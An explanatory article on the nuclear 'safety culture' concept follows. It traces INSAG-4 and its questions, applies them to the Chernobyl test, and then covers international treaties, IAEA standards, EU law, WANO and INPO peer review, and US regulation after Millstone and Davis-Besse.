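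The section on individuals starts from the view that people cause most problems at a plant but are also very good at noticing them. According to INSAG, a questioning attitude, "a rigorous and prudent approach", and communication together make a major contribution to safety. A questioning attitude means asking eleven questions before a task. A rigorous and prudent approach includes following procedures, expecting the unexpected, refusing to take shortcuts, and stopping to think when a problem arises. Communication means getting information from others and passing it on, recording results, and suggesting improvements.

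These habits can conflict when someone with a questioning attitude concludes that a procedure they are supposed to follow rigorously is wrong. INSAG noticed the difficulty. INSAG-4 suggests that assessors ask what staff would do if they found an apparent mistake in a written procedure, but it gives no model answer. INSAG-7 comes closer to one, saying that if a test procedure proves defective, staff should stop the test while others evaluate any change through a process planned beforehand.

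### Governments, regulators, designers and researchers

INSAG applied its requirements well beyond the power plant. INSAG-4 says governments should give regulators money, powers and protection, keep conflicts of interest to a minimum, and share safety information with other countries. It also says officials who regulate electricity prices should remember that decisions based purely on cost can harm reactor safety.

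INSAG-4 says that regulators need a safety culture of their own, including a safety policy statement. Their relationship with operating companies should be open and cooperative but still formal, since the two have different responsibilities. Regulators should discuss controversial subjects openly and let companies comment on proposed safety objectives. Their rules should be clear but not so prescriptive that they prevent useful innovation.

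The list reflects the interests of the industry as well as the public. One question is how often unclear rules or late decisions by the regulator have delayed projects or reduced production. The question is reasonable, since vague rules help nobody, but a regulator that worried too much about the answer might become reluctant to delay anything. The Soviet Union had a weak regulator. According to the commission's report in INSAG-7, the country's nuclear safety committee had existed for only three years before Chernobyl and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity.

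INSAG expected design organizations to call in outside experts when they lacked experience, and gave software as an example. Designers should also have a formal way to tell operating companies about new information that might invalidate an earlier safety analysis. Researchers should follow relevant work around the world, make sure the people responsible for safety hear about it in time, and watch for misuse of their own results.

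### The questions in the appendix

INSAG expected every organization to read all this and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added more concrete descriptions of good practice and an appendix of 143 numbered questions, many with several parts. Of these, 22 concern governments and regulators, 105 operating companies, eight research organizations and eight design organizations. The two longest groups cover the attitudes of individuals (20 questions) and managers (19).

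The questions in INSAG-4 vary a good deal in what they require for an answer:

- "Does the corporate board have expertise in nuclear plant safety?"
- "How frequently are production requirements permitted to interfere with scheduled training?"
- "What attitude do individuals take towards their own mistakes that might prejudice safety?"
- "Do researchers identify the shortcomings and limitations of their results?"

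An assessor could answer the question about training from the plant's records. To answer the one about mistakes, the assessor would have to talk to staff and judge whether they are being frank. Other questions cover overtime, leaks, how tidy the logbooks are, and how much of their time shift leaders spend on administration.

INSAG said it did not want people to use the appendix as a yes/no checklist, because no list could be complete and a long one could not fit every organization. The appendix was meant mainly to make people think about their own work, and readers could add their own questions. The third proposition gives another reason to avoid a checklist, since a company could score full marks by carrying out every practice mechanically and still lack a safety culture.

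Many of the questions can be answered yes or no, such as whether the company has issued a safety policy. INSAG often added a second part that is harder to evade. For example, after asking whether senior management periodically reviews the resources for safety, it asked "With what results?" Wahlström thought that using question lists literally and without understanding could direct attention to the wrong things, and warned that a company might improve its indicators without improving safety.

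Blix had promised a basis for judging how effective a safety culture was, but INSAG refused to make the appendix a checklist, and its questions have no scores, weights or pass mark. Two careful assessors could therefore put the same questions to the same people and disagree about the plant. INSAG accepted this because it intended the questions mainly for self-examination, but it makes them a poor basis for comparing companies.

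The appendix seems unlikely to solve the problem that INSAG had foreseen, because a complacent company would probably give itself complacent answers. Specific questions, such as those asking for actual cases in which someone's attitude to safety affected a promotion, make this a little harder. But a later collection of good practices, which the IAEA prepared at meetings in 1995 and 1996, recognised much the same difficulty. An organization's existing culture was likely to influence whether it saw an example as a goal, as something it already did, or even as undesirable.

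### The eleven questions at Chernobyl

INSAG wanted individuals to ask its eleven questions before any task that affects safety. In routine work the answers should come almost automatically, while unfamiliar work needs more deliberate thought. The decision at about 01:00 to run the Chernobyl turbine test at 200 MW(th), when the programme called for at least 700, was far from routine and needed that kind of thought.

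The answers below rest mainly on INSAG-7 and the Soviet commission's report printed with it. They benefit from hindsight, since INSAG published the questions almost five years after the accident.

| INSAG's question | Could the control-room staff have answered it? |
|---|---|
| Do I understand the task? | In part. They knew the electrical purpose of the test, but the people who wrote the programme did not know how the reactor would behave. |
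| What are my responsibilities? | Mostly. The rules required a shutdown if the reserve of control rods fell to 15, but the section on planned shutdowns did not mention the reserve. |
| How do they relate to safety? | Not fully. They thought the reserve was for keeping the power evenly spread. |
| Do I have the necessary knowledge to proceed? | Yes, and the honest answer was no. They had no current figure for the reserve and little or no experience of controlling a reactor in this state. |
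| What are the responsibilities of others? | In part. They knew who was directing the test, but the rules did not require any designer or regulator to approve it. |
| Are there any unusual circumstances? | Yes. The power had collapsed, and the reactor was far below the planned level. |
| Do I need any assistance? | Yes. They could have postponed the test and asked for advice. |
| What can go wrong? | No. They did not know that the shutdown system could increase the power. |
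| What could be the consequences of failure or error? | No. The designers had insisted that this type of reactor was extremely safe. |
| What should be done to prevent failures? | In part. They could have kept to the test programme, but did not know how much the position of the rods mattered. |
| What do I do if a fault occurs? | They had an answer, which was to press the shutdown button. It was the wrong answer for this reactor. |

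The questions about knowledge, unusual circumstances and assistance support INSAG's criticism of the staff. The test was many hours late because another power station had been slow to start up, as Dyatlov explained in *How it was* (1991). By the time the staff were ready, the reactor was difficult to control. It was at 200 MW(th), about 6 per cent of full power, and the automatic system that used sensors inside the core needed at least 10 per cent to work. The detectors outside the core could not show how the power was spread within it. According to INSAG-7, staff in such conditions had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, and might need to make as many as 1,000 adjustments an hour.

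INSAG complained that the staff "did not stop and think". Stopping to think is almost exactly what INSAG-4 had told individuals to do, and the shift foreman, Akimov, may have tried. Chernobyl Critical's *Part 2*, a blog post, quotes Yuri Tregub, a witness at the 1987 trial, who recalled an exchange between Akimov and Dyatlov shortly after midnight. Tregub said that Dyatlov wanted to work at 200 MW and that Akimov, with the test programme in his hands, clearly objected. This is weak evidence, because Tregub was judging partly by Akimov's face and gestures and did not hear a direct order. But the plant's records do show 720 MW(th) at 00:05, within the range the programme required, and only about 500 just before the power collapsed at 00:28. If Tregub was right, Akimov's questioning attitude was of little use when his superior disagreed.

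Chernobyl's written procedures told staff to bring the reactor down to between 200 and 300 MW(th) after certain automatic power reductions, and set no limit on how long it could stay there. The Soviet commission described how an ordinary automatic reduction from full power could, about an hour later, leave the reactor in a state similar to the one before the accident, without anyone breaking a rule. Shutting it down then might have caused the same accident.

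The staff had even less chance of answering the question of what could go wrong. Specialists had detected the dangerous effect of the control rods at Ignalina and at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself, during its first start-up in late 1983, but nobody explained it to the people on shift. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor's documents did not mention that with a low reserve the protection system could have the opposite of its intended effect.

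The last question is the most troubling, because the staff had every reason to expect the emergency button to stop the reactor. The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 using the emergency protection system would probably have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If so, a member of staff who went through all eleven questions at 01:00, decided the test was unsafe and pressed the button might have caused the accident the questions were meant to prevent. The better time to stop was around midnight, before the power fell.

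INSAG would not have accepted ignorance as a complete excuse. It argued in INSAG-7 that leaving almost all the rods fully raised would have weakened the protection system even if their design had been sound, because a rod at the very edge of the core takes time to have much effect. INSAG thought this should have been "second nature" to any responsible operating staff. That is a fair criticism of how the plant was run, but staff learn such things from training and safety analysis, and INSAG found both inadequate. The commission also cited psychological studies that found the Chernobyl personnel fairly typical of those at Soviet plants.

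People elsewhere could have answered the missing questions. In December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that triggering the emergency system at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident, but the chief design engineer did not carry them out. In its appendix, INSAG-4 asks research organizations about warnings that might overturn an earlier safety analysis: "What is the appeal route if the first level of notification is ineffective?"

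## How the concept entered international rules and industry standards

INSAG-4 had no legal force, so companies were free to ignore its 143 questions. But over the next 25 years, governments and companies wrote safety culture into a treaty, European law, the IAEA's safety requirements and the standards that nuclear companies use to inspect each other. These texts vary greatly in what they require, and some of the most demanding wording is in documents that no state has to follow.

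### Advice from the IAEA and INSAG

For several years after Chernobyl, people used the term "safety culture" mainly to say that somebody lacked it. *Safety culture in nuclear installations*, a summary of an April 1995 meeting of some 250 experts in Vienna, calls this unfortunate and presents INSAG-4 as the remedy. By then many institutions had adopted INSAG-4, often with their own definitions alongside INSAG's.

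A definition did not tell a plant manager what to do on Monday morning. In 1997 the IAEA published its collection of good practices. A fuller guide followed, the IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), which acknowledged that many people knew the definition but that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it. Some countries had turned to the behavioural sciences for help, while others relied on quality management, and the agency recommended a balance of the two. It also described three stages through which organizations seemed to pass:

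1. The organization sees safety as something that outsiders require of it, and tries to comply with the rules.
2. Good safety performance becomes one of the organization's own goals, which managers pursue through targets and better planning.
3. People at every level believe that they can always improve safety, and take part in doing so.

The agency meant companies to use the stages to diagnose themselves, and allowed that one company might show features of all three at once.

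INSAG wrote two further reports that correspond roughly to the later stages. INSAG-13, *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), dealt with the organizational arrangements that support a safety culture, such as clear goals and processes for reaching them. INSAG-15, *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), was mostly about the third stage. INSAG thought most nuclear organizations had good engineering and clear safety goals, but that fewer had most of their people actively involved in improving safety. At the second stage, specialists often still ran safety and imposed it on workers with little consultation.

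INSAG-15 is more practical than INSAG-4. It warns executives that most people are "adept at spotting mismatches between fine words and reality", and asks whether safety comes first on the agenda at their meetings and whether staff can remember the main points of the company's vision. It also explains how respect for procedures breaks down. Workers who see no point in a minor rule find a way around it, the habit spreads, and eventually they no longer feel bound by even vital procedures. INSAG recommended having fewer, simpler procedures, explaining the reasons for them, and involving their users in writing them.

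None of this advice was binding. INSAG-15 says that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated", and asks regulators only to understand how their own actions affect a company's efforts. Yet the IAEA had noted in 1998 that two of its earlier standards, on radioactive waste and radiation protection, contained firm requirements on safety culture. The two positions are compatible if rules cover what managers do, such as training staff or commissioning an assessment, rather than what people believe. The later treaty, laws and standards nearly all follow this approach.

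### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

States adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) in Vienna on 17 June 1994, and it came into force on 24 October 1996. It covers land-based civil nuclear power plants. By April 2026 it had 98 parties, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026).

In the preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the parties declare themselves "desiring to promote an effective nuclear safety culture". A preamble can help lawyers interpret a treaty, but it imposes no duties. The closest binding provision is Article 10, which requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure that organizations directly involved with nuclear installations establish policies that give due priority to nuclear safety.

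Article 10 is weaker than INSAG-4. It requires "due" priority for safety where INSAG had wanted "overriding" priority, although "due" avoids INSAG's difficulty in reconciling an overriding priority with giving each issue attention in proportion to its significance. The article also concerns policies, so a state could arguably comply by making every operating company adopt a written safety policy, but INSAG had warned that good practices were not enough if people carried them out mechanically.

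The Convention relies on states reporting to each other. Article 4 requires each party to take the legal and administrative steps needed to meet its obligations, and Article 5 requires it to report on those steps before each review meeting. According to the British regulator, ONR (2026), each country submits a report every three years for the other countries to review. They send written questions in advance and discuss the answers in Vienna. There are no inspections or court-imposed fines, and the preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. The United States needed no new legislation to comply.

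World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety* reported that the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety stressed the importance of sustaining and enhancing safety culture at their seventh review meeting in 2017. The tenth meeting took place on 13–24 April 2026, according to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). Vietnam, which is restarting its nuclear power programme, told the other parties at that meeting that it still had to develop methods for assessing safety culture, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms commitment to peaceful nuclear energy development*. Getting a government to admit such a gap to experts from other countries is useful, even though the Convention sets no deadline for closing it.

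The reports also draw on the industry's view of itself. The NRC prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) jointly with INPO, which American nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island. INPO knows more than most about how those companies run their plants, but it also belongs to them.

Review by other states depends on each state caring what the others think. At the 2026 meeting, the British government said that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant was preventing Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control. Russia is also a party to the Convention, and the other parties could do little except criticize it further.

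### The IAEA's requirements

The IAEA's formal standards rank above INSAG's reports and come in three kinds. Safety Fundamentals state principles, Safety Requirements say what organizations "shall" do, and Safety Guides say what they "should" do. Outside the agency's own operations and those it assists, even the requirements are legally binding only if a country adopts them in its own regulations.

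In 2006 the agency included safety culture in its highest-ranking safety standard, *Fundamental Safety Principles*. Slides by Monica Haage of the IAEA quote its requirement that a safety culture "must be integrated in the management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organization runs itself. GS-R-3, a set of requirements from the same year, required organizations to use this system to promote and support a strong safety culture. They had to give staff a common understanding of safety culture, support people in working safely, reinforce a questioning attitude and keep looking for improvements. GS-R-3 thus turned the quality-management approach of the 1998 guide into requirements. Auditors could check the documents that a management system produces.

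GSR Part 2, *Leadership and Management for Safety*, replaced GS-R-3 in 2016. The main change, reflected in the new title, was the emphasis on leadership. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety*, Juan Carlos Lentijo, the IAEA's deputy director general, said the revision showed that putting safety first was a job for chief executives as well as for staff "on the control room floor". When INSAG first used the phrase "safety culture" 30 years earlier, it was mostly about control-room staff.

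Several of the 14 requirements in GSR Part 2 bear on safety culture:

- **Requirement 2:** managers shall demonstrate leadership for safety and commitment to it.
- **Requirement 12:** everyone in the organization, from senior managers downwards, shall foster a strong safety culture. Managers must support trust and communication, the reporting of problems, and a questioning and learning attitude, and must discourage complacency.
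- **Requirement 14:** senior managers shall "regularly commission assessments of leadership for safety and of safety culture". The organization's self-assessment must cover every level and function and make use of recognized experts, and managers must communicate the results at all levels and act on them.

Requirement 14 is the easiest to check, because an inspector can ask to see the assessment. It also goes well beyond INSAG-4, whose questions companies were free to ignore. But it does not set a standard that the culture has to meet. If an assessment found that staff were afraid to report faults, managers would have to tell everyone about the finding and act on it. An inspector could check that they had done so, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff were any less afraid.

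### European law

The European Union turned the aspiration in the Convention's preamble into a legal duty, but not in its first nuclear safety directive, from 2009. That directive mentioned safety culture only in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain why a law exists but do not create duties of their own. The recital described a strong safety culture as one of the fundamental principles of safety management.

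After the 2011 Fukushima accident, European countries carried out "stress tests" of their reactors, and the results contributed to an amended EU directive on nuclear safety in July 2014. According to the German environment ministry's page *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, the directive contained the first substantive technical rules at EU level, including some on safety culture. Article 8b requires member states to make both the regulator and the licence holder take measures to "promote and enhance an effective nuclear safety culture". Apart from "and enhance", this phrase repeats the Convention's preamble, but the directive makes it an obligation for states.

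The article requires management systems to give due priority to nuclear safety and to encourage staff at all levels to question how well safety principles work in practice and to report problems promptly. It also requires licence holders to record and evaluate operating experience, report significant events to the regulator, and provide education and training. An inspector can check most of these measures, which regulate conduct in the hope that a safety culture will follow.

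Member states had until 15 August 2017 to put the directive into national law, according to Euratom's report to the Convention's seventh review meeting. The European Commission can take a state that fails to do so to the EU's Court of Justice, which makes this obligation much stronger than the Convention's. The directive also carried some of the IAEA's ideas into binding law, so a French or Finnish company must now follow, as national law, ideas that began as INSAG's advice. According to its recitals, the 2009 directive reflected both the Convention and the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals.

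### Why companies let rivals inspect them

The industry acted before these rules were in place. In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl and before INSAG-4 was published, nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Its main tool is peer review, in which experienced staff from other plants visit a station, watch people at work and give its managers a confidential report. WANO cannot legally compel anyone to act on the findings.

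Some of these companies compete, and many belong to governments that distrust each other, but they probably agreed to this because an accident at one plant harms them all. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl accident, which involved a type of reactor that Italy did not have, and their government closed the country's plants. Germany permanently shut eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident. Companies could lose their plants after an accident elsewhere, however well they ran their own, so they had good reason to care about how other companies ran theirs.

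Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this situation. Rees called the result "communitarian regulation" (quoted in Knief, 2013), meaning that an industry has a clear morality of its own and enough "communal pressure" to make its members act responsibly.

A shared interest does not fully explain why companies took part in peer review, because each could still gain by leaving the effort to the others. It probably helped that peer review had few drawbacks for them. Electricity companies in different countries rarely competed for customers, so they gave away little by showing each other how they ran a reactor. The visitors also learned from the visit, and confidentiality kept bad reports out of the newspapers. A government that would never have let a foreign regulator inspect its reactors could accept a visit from engineers from foreign power companies,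 even during the Cold War.

Knief describes one such visit, by a team organized by WANO's Paris centre, to a station whose staff had stopped calculating in advance the point at which the reactor would start its chain reaction. The company's own reactor engineers supported this change. Control-room staff also spent a good deal of time away from their panels during shift briefings, and were expected to go behind the panels for routine checks. The team treated these facts together as a weakness in safety culture, though each might have passed as a local habit on its own.

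Because of confidentiality, the public cannot see whether a station corrected what its visitors found, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the industry's own account of how well the pressure works. The motive for that pressure has not weakened, since each new operating company is another whose mistakes would hurt the others. WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, told its general meeting in 2026 that as nuclear power expanded, its success would depend on learning faster and collaborating more deeply, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

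### Principles, traits and changing definitions

In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO convened an advisory group, which produced *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004, with eight principles and a new definition. The following year INPO added safety culture to its teams' criteria for evaluating plants, and it later gave station staff a survey to complete before each evaluation. All American nuclear operating companies belong to INPO, so their peers now judged them on safety culture, although the law still did not require it.

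The NRC meanwhile had its own vocabulary. INPO wrote of principles and attributes and the NRC of components and aspects, and people at the plants became confused about what a healthy safety culture was supposed to include. The regulator, the industry and members of the public worked on a common language at four workshops between December 2011 and January 2013, as the NRC later described. The NRC had already issued a policy statement in 2011 with nine traits. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) contains ten, the extra one being decision-making:

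- individual commitment to safety: personal accountability, a questioning attitude and safety communication;
- management commitment to safety: leadership accountability, decision-making and a respectful work environment;
- management systems: continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, an environment for raising concerns, and work processes.

INPO defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that puts safety ahead of competing priorities. It likens the three groups to INSAG-4's levels of individuals, managers and policy. INPO divides each trait into more specific attributes, some of which are more precise than anything in INSAG-4. Under decision-making, for example, staff must establish that an action is safe before they go ahead, rather than rely on nobody having shown it to be unsafe. At Chernobyl, where the turbine test went ahead at 200 MW(th) because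 nobody stopped it, this rule would have required someone to justify running the test at that power.

WANO adopted the traits in 2013. Companies have since adapted them to their own circumstances, sometimes oddly. Paks II. Ltd., which is building new reactors in Hungary, decided that the attribute "Challenge the Unknown" applied mainly to running a plant, and postponed establishing it until the company prepared for operation. Under that attribute, INPO says people should stop when they face uncertain conditions. Designers and builders also face such conditions, and the fault in the RBMK's control rods began with its designers.

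The definitions also changed as they passed between organizations. INPO's 2012 wording matches the NRC's, and WANO uses it too.

| Definition | What safety culture consists of | Whose it is | How safety ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (INSAG-4, 1991) | "Characteristics and attitudes" | Organizations and individuals | Plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants |
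| IAEA (GSR Part 2, 2016) | The same | The same | The same, but for all "issues relating to protection and safety" |
| INPO (2004) | "Values and behaviors" | An organization, whose leaders model them and whose members internalize them | Nuclear safety is "the overriding priority" |
| NRC (2011), INPO (2012) and WANO (2013) | "Core values and behaviors" | Leaders and individuals with a "collective commitment" | They "emphasize safety over competing goals" to protect people and the environment |

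The IAEA has kept INSAG's definition almost unchanged. Its only significant change was to replace plant safety with "protection and safety", which extends the definition to hospitals, waste stores and anywhere else that radiation could harm people.

In the United States, INPO and the NRC went further, replacing attitudes with values and behaviours. Assessors can observe behaviour, whereas INSAG had needed a separate proposition, that attitudes lead to visible signs, to connect its definition to evidence. The American wording also names leaders, whom INSAG-4 covered only with the word "individuals".

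The newer wording is less exact about how much safety should count. The phrase "emphasize safety over competing goals" acknowledges that other goals compete with safety, but a company could emphasize safety in its speeches and still postpone a repair. INPO explained that it wanted a definition for all industries that use nuclear technology, and insisted that safety remained the overriding priority at power plants. The new definition also omits the idea of attention in proportion to significance, although under the trait about solving problems, staff should still correct issues "commensurate with their significance".

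INPO also addressed cost, which Wahlström thought INSAG had neglected. It called safety, production and cost control "quite complementary" and said that most plants achieved all three. This may be true over a decade, since an unsafe plant eventually stops producing, but it is less helpful to a shift manager who has to choose between them on a given night.

### One model for all of them

Regulators and companies in other countries now had several frameworks to follow, with similar aims but different structures. In 2011 and 2012 the IAEA, WANO, INPO, the NRC and other regulators agreed to bring their frameworks closer together. At first they did not address a deeper problem, which was that the frameworks were designed for power plants and came mostly from Western countries.

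In February 2016, 350 people from 56 member states attended an IAEA conference. According to the IAEA's *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety*, participants doubted that ideas developed largely in English-speaking countries translated easily into other languages and political settings. Workshops that year drew on frameworks from the United States, Japan, Finland and the international bodies, and others in 2017 dealt with medicine.

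The result was the IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020). It has ten traits and 43 attributes and closely resembles WANO's version of the INPO list, so American companies supplied most of the structure of a model meant to be less Western. The changes are mainly in the wording. "Personal accountability" became "individual responsibility", which is easier to translate, and the drafters left out the word "nuclear" in most places. They also added a few attributes, including "resilience", the ability to adapt when no procedure applies. The ten people credited with drafting and reviewing the model came from the IAEA, WANO's centres in Tokyo and Moscow, the NRC, the Finnish regulator, the French company EDF and a few other organizations.

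The harmonized model is voluntary. The IAEA issued it as a working document, with a warning on the cover that it was not an official publication, and recommended that each industry adapt it. In 2020 the IAEA expected to include the model in new guidance by the end of that year. In August 2025 *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), a draft Safety Guide on how to meet GSR Part 2 with the model as its appendix, was still in final editing and endorsement. A Safety Guide contains only recommendations, but it is part of the agency's official standards, which national regulators often draw on when they write their own rules.

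The draft adds some useful recommendations to the list of traits. A company's safety policy should say clearly that project schedules and overall performance do not override safety. Owners should challenge senior managers on safety, and managers should make sure that performance indicators do not discourage the behaviour that safety depends on.

The drafters also changed what leaders should tell their staff about priorities. Under INPO's 2012 attribute, leaders were to say that nuclear safety was the "overriding priority". Under the 2020 model, they were to say that safety "is emphasized over competing goals", and under the 2025 draft, that it "is prioritized" over those goals. The agency has thus moved some way back towards INSAG's original wording.

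The IAEA has not settled on one name for the concept. GSR Part 2 uses both "safety culture" and "culture for safety", and so does the draft guide. Participants at the 2016 conference had recommended the second phrase because they thought people treated safety culture as separate from the rest of an organization's culture. A commenter on the draft pointed out that the agency's glossary defined only "safety culture" and asked the agency to state that the two phrases meant the same thing or explain the difference. The IAEA (2025) rejected the proposal after an internal discussion.

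## How regulators in the United States and Japan used it

A nuclear regulator can fine a company or keep its reactor shut, which neither the IAEA nor WANO can do. But it has to justify such steps, which is much easier for a cracked pipe than for a manager's attitude. Regulators in the United States and Japan long avoided judging the management of nuclear companies and took up safety culture mainly after serious failures.

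### Regulating plants rather than people

The NRC traditionally thought that it should regulate power plants and leave the management of people to their employers. This was partly for safety, because managers who took orders from inspectors might stop feeling responsible for the results. *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Alexander, 2004), describes the convention that regulators stay out of management decisions until a serious incident has happened or is about to happen, when it is rather late to improve the management.

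The NRC's own inquiry into Three Mile Island blamed management more than hardware, which made management hard for the agency to ignore. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety*, a blog post, summarises research by Thomas Wellock, the NRC's official historian, on what the agency did next. In 1982 it commissioned research on management from Battelle, a research institute. A few years later it left much of the problem to INPO, partly to avoid friction with the industry. In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences panel urged the NRC to give the research high priority. Moray told the NRC's safety advisers that "management can make or break a plant" when speaking to them about the panel's work.

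The NRC turned to behavioural scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory because it wanted to include management in probabilistic risk assessment, a method that combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts into an estimate of how likely an accident is. That required a number for the quality of a company's organization. The Brookhaven researchers identified more than 20 promising factors and grouped them under control systems, communications, culture, decision-making and personnel. They proposed measuring these factors with surveys, checklists of behaviour, structured interviews and rating scales.

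The NRC gave up this research in the mid-1990s. The measurements were expensive and required outsiders to question a company's staff about how it worked, which the companies strongly opposed. The researchers also had trouble showing that the factors correlated with safety performance. These difficulties probably made each other worse, because researchers needed access to many plants to find a reliable correlation, and without one the NRC had little to justify that access.

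Some of the agency's own staff also resisted. Valerie Barnes, a psychologist there, recalled that her engineering colleagues dismissed her methods as "fluffy". The engineers had a point about precision. When the researchers Weil and Apostolakis used the causes of real incidents to reduce a list of 20 organizational factors to six, they dropped safety culture. According to Alexander, they thought it mattered but found it too general to use.

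In April 2000 the NRC introduced a new inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process. It replaced the pooled staff judgements the agency had used since 1980, which critics considered inconsistent and highly subjective. Inspectors graded each problem they found by its effect on risk, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. The NRC used these grades, together with data such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, to decide how closely to watch a plant. It did not score the plant's safety culture, and expected bad management to show up in the findings and the data early enough for it to act.

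### Fear at Millstone

The NRC had meanwhile found one part of safety culture that it could regulate, whether workers felt safe reporting problems. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum 2017), a report for the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how this happened at Millstone, a three-reactor station in Connecticut.

Used fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor stops. The licence for Millstone's Unit 1 therefore required staff to wait 150 hours after a shutdown before moving fuel into a storage pool, but they often started sooner. They also routinely moved the entire core, although the safety studies were based on moving only part of it. This put more heat into the pool than its cooling system was designed to remove.

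All three reactors were out of service by early 1996 because of these and many other problems. Unit 1 never restarted. One of the other two stayed shut for more than two years, and the other for more than three. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record. The owner, an independent contractor and the NRC each investigated and found that problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. In 1997, 39 per cent of the workforce said they knew colleagues who had raised concerns and suffered for it.

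The NRC fined the owner for individual acts of retaliation and ordered it to hire an outside firm to oversee its programme for handling employees' concerns. In May 1996 the agency also issued a policy on the freedom of nuclear workers to raise safety concerns, which NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* still lists. The agency calls what it wanted a "safety conscious work environment". This was easier to enforce than a questioning attitude, because retaliation often leaves evidence, such as a dismissal or a sudden bad appraisal, and a victim willing to complain.

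According to Lochbaum, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about the refuelling practices at Millstone and tolerated them until its internal watchdog, the Inspector General, identified the violations.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In January 2002 the NRC published the survey of research in which Sorensen concluded that the role of regulators in fostering safety culture "remains unclear". Two months later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

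The lid is a thick dome of ordinary steel with a thin stainless-steel lining. Narrow metal tubes pass through it so that the control rods can move in and out of the core. The cooling water contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons, and the acid can corrode ordinary steel. The hole took years to form:

1. Some of the tubes cracked, and a small amount of cooling water leaked onto the top of the lid, where it left deposits of boric acid.
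2. Staff found deposits during refuelling shutdowns, but the structure around the lid made it hard to see and clean. Engineers proposed cutting larger openings, and managers repeatedly put the work off.
3. In 1999, rust-coloured particles began to clog the filters of radiation monitors in the containment building. Staff changed the filters, sometimes every other day, without finding where the rust came from.
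4. During the 2000 shutdown, workers saw reddish-brown deposits on the lid. They removed some of them, and the company restarted the reactor.
5. In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its tubes, the NRC asked the companies whose reactors were most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, but the company wanted to wait for its next refuelling. They compromised on 16 February 2002.
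6. In early March, while workers were repairing the tubes, one of them shifted. The workers cleared away the deposits around it and found the cavity.

The acid had eaten through nearly six inches of steel, and a layer about a quarter of an inch thick held back the cooling water. Lochbaum thinks that if this layer had burst, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. He blames managers who obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart quickly.

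In 2003 the NRC compared the two cases. Employees at Millstone had been afraid to raise issues, while those at Davis-Besse raised them but the company did little or nothing in response. Many employees at Davis-Besse felt free to speak, so a regulator that checked only for the fear found at Millstone could have missed the problem.

The NRC had considered Davis-Besse one of the best plants in its region, perhaps in the country, and had moved inspectors to other plants. Its new oversight process had given no warning. The Inspector General later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay until February largely to limit the cost to the company. Like the plant's managers, the NRC had let production compete with safety.

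The shutdown lasted two years, and the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million. The agency allowed a restart in March 2004 on condition that an independent firm assess the plant's safety culture every year for at least five years.

### A place in the inspection programme

In August 2004 the Commission, the appointees who head the NRC, told its staff to give safety culture more weight when inspecting all plants. The changes took effect in 2006. When inspectors find a problem, they now also record its likely cause, which the NRC calls a "cross-cutting aspect" because the same cause can affect many parts of a plant. The NRC's later list had 23 aspects in three areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and the freedom to raise concerns. If enough findings in a year share a cause, the NRC declares a "theme". If the theme persists, it can declare a formal issue.

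When a plant's performance has declined, NRC inspectors determine for themselves whether weaknesses in safety culture contributed. At the plants with the worst performance, the NRC carries out its own assessment of safety culture.

This approach cleverly avoided the old objection to regulating people. An inspector starts from a fault in the plant, such as a wrongly assembled valve, and works back to the training or supervision behind it. The drawback is that the NRC has nothing to count when a weak culture has not yet produced a fault, or has produced one that nobody has noticed.

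*Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* is too harsh in concluding that the NRC has almost no ability to oversee safety culture, since the 2006 changes applied to every operating plant. But the NRC has used these powers sparingly. In 2015 it raised the threshold for a theme from four findings with the same aspect to six. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), plants have since crossed the new thresholds 18 times, and would have crossed the old one 89 times. The NRC declared only two formal issues in that period. Its staff took this as a sign that companies were correcting themselves in time, but some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high.

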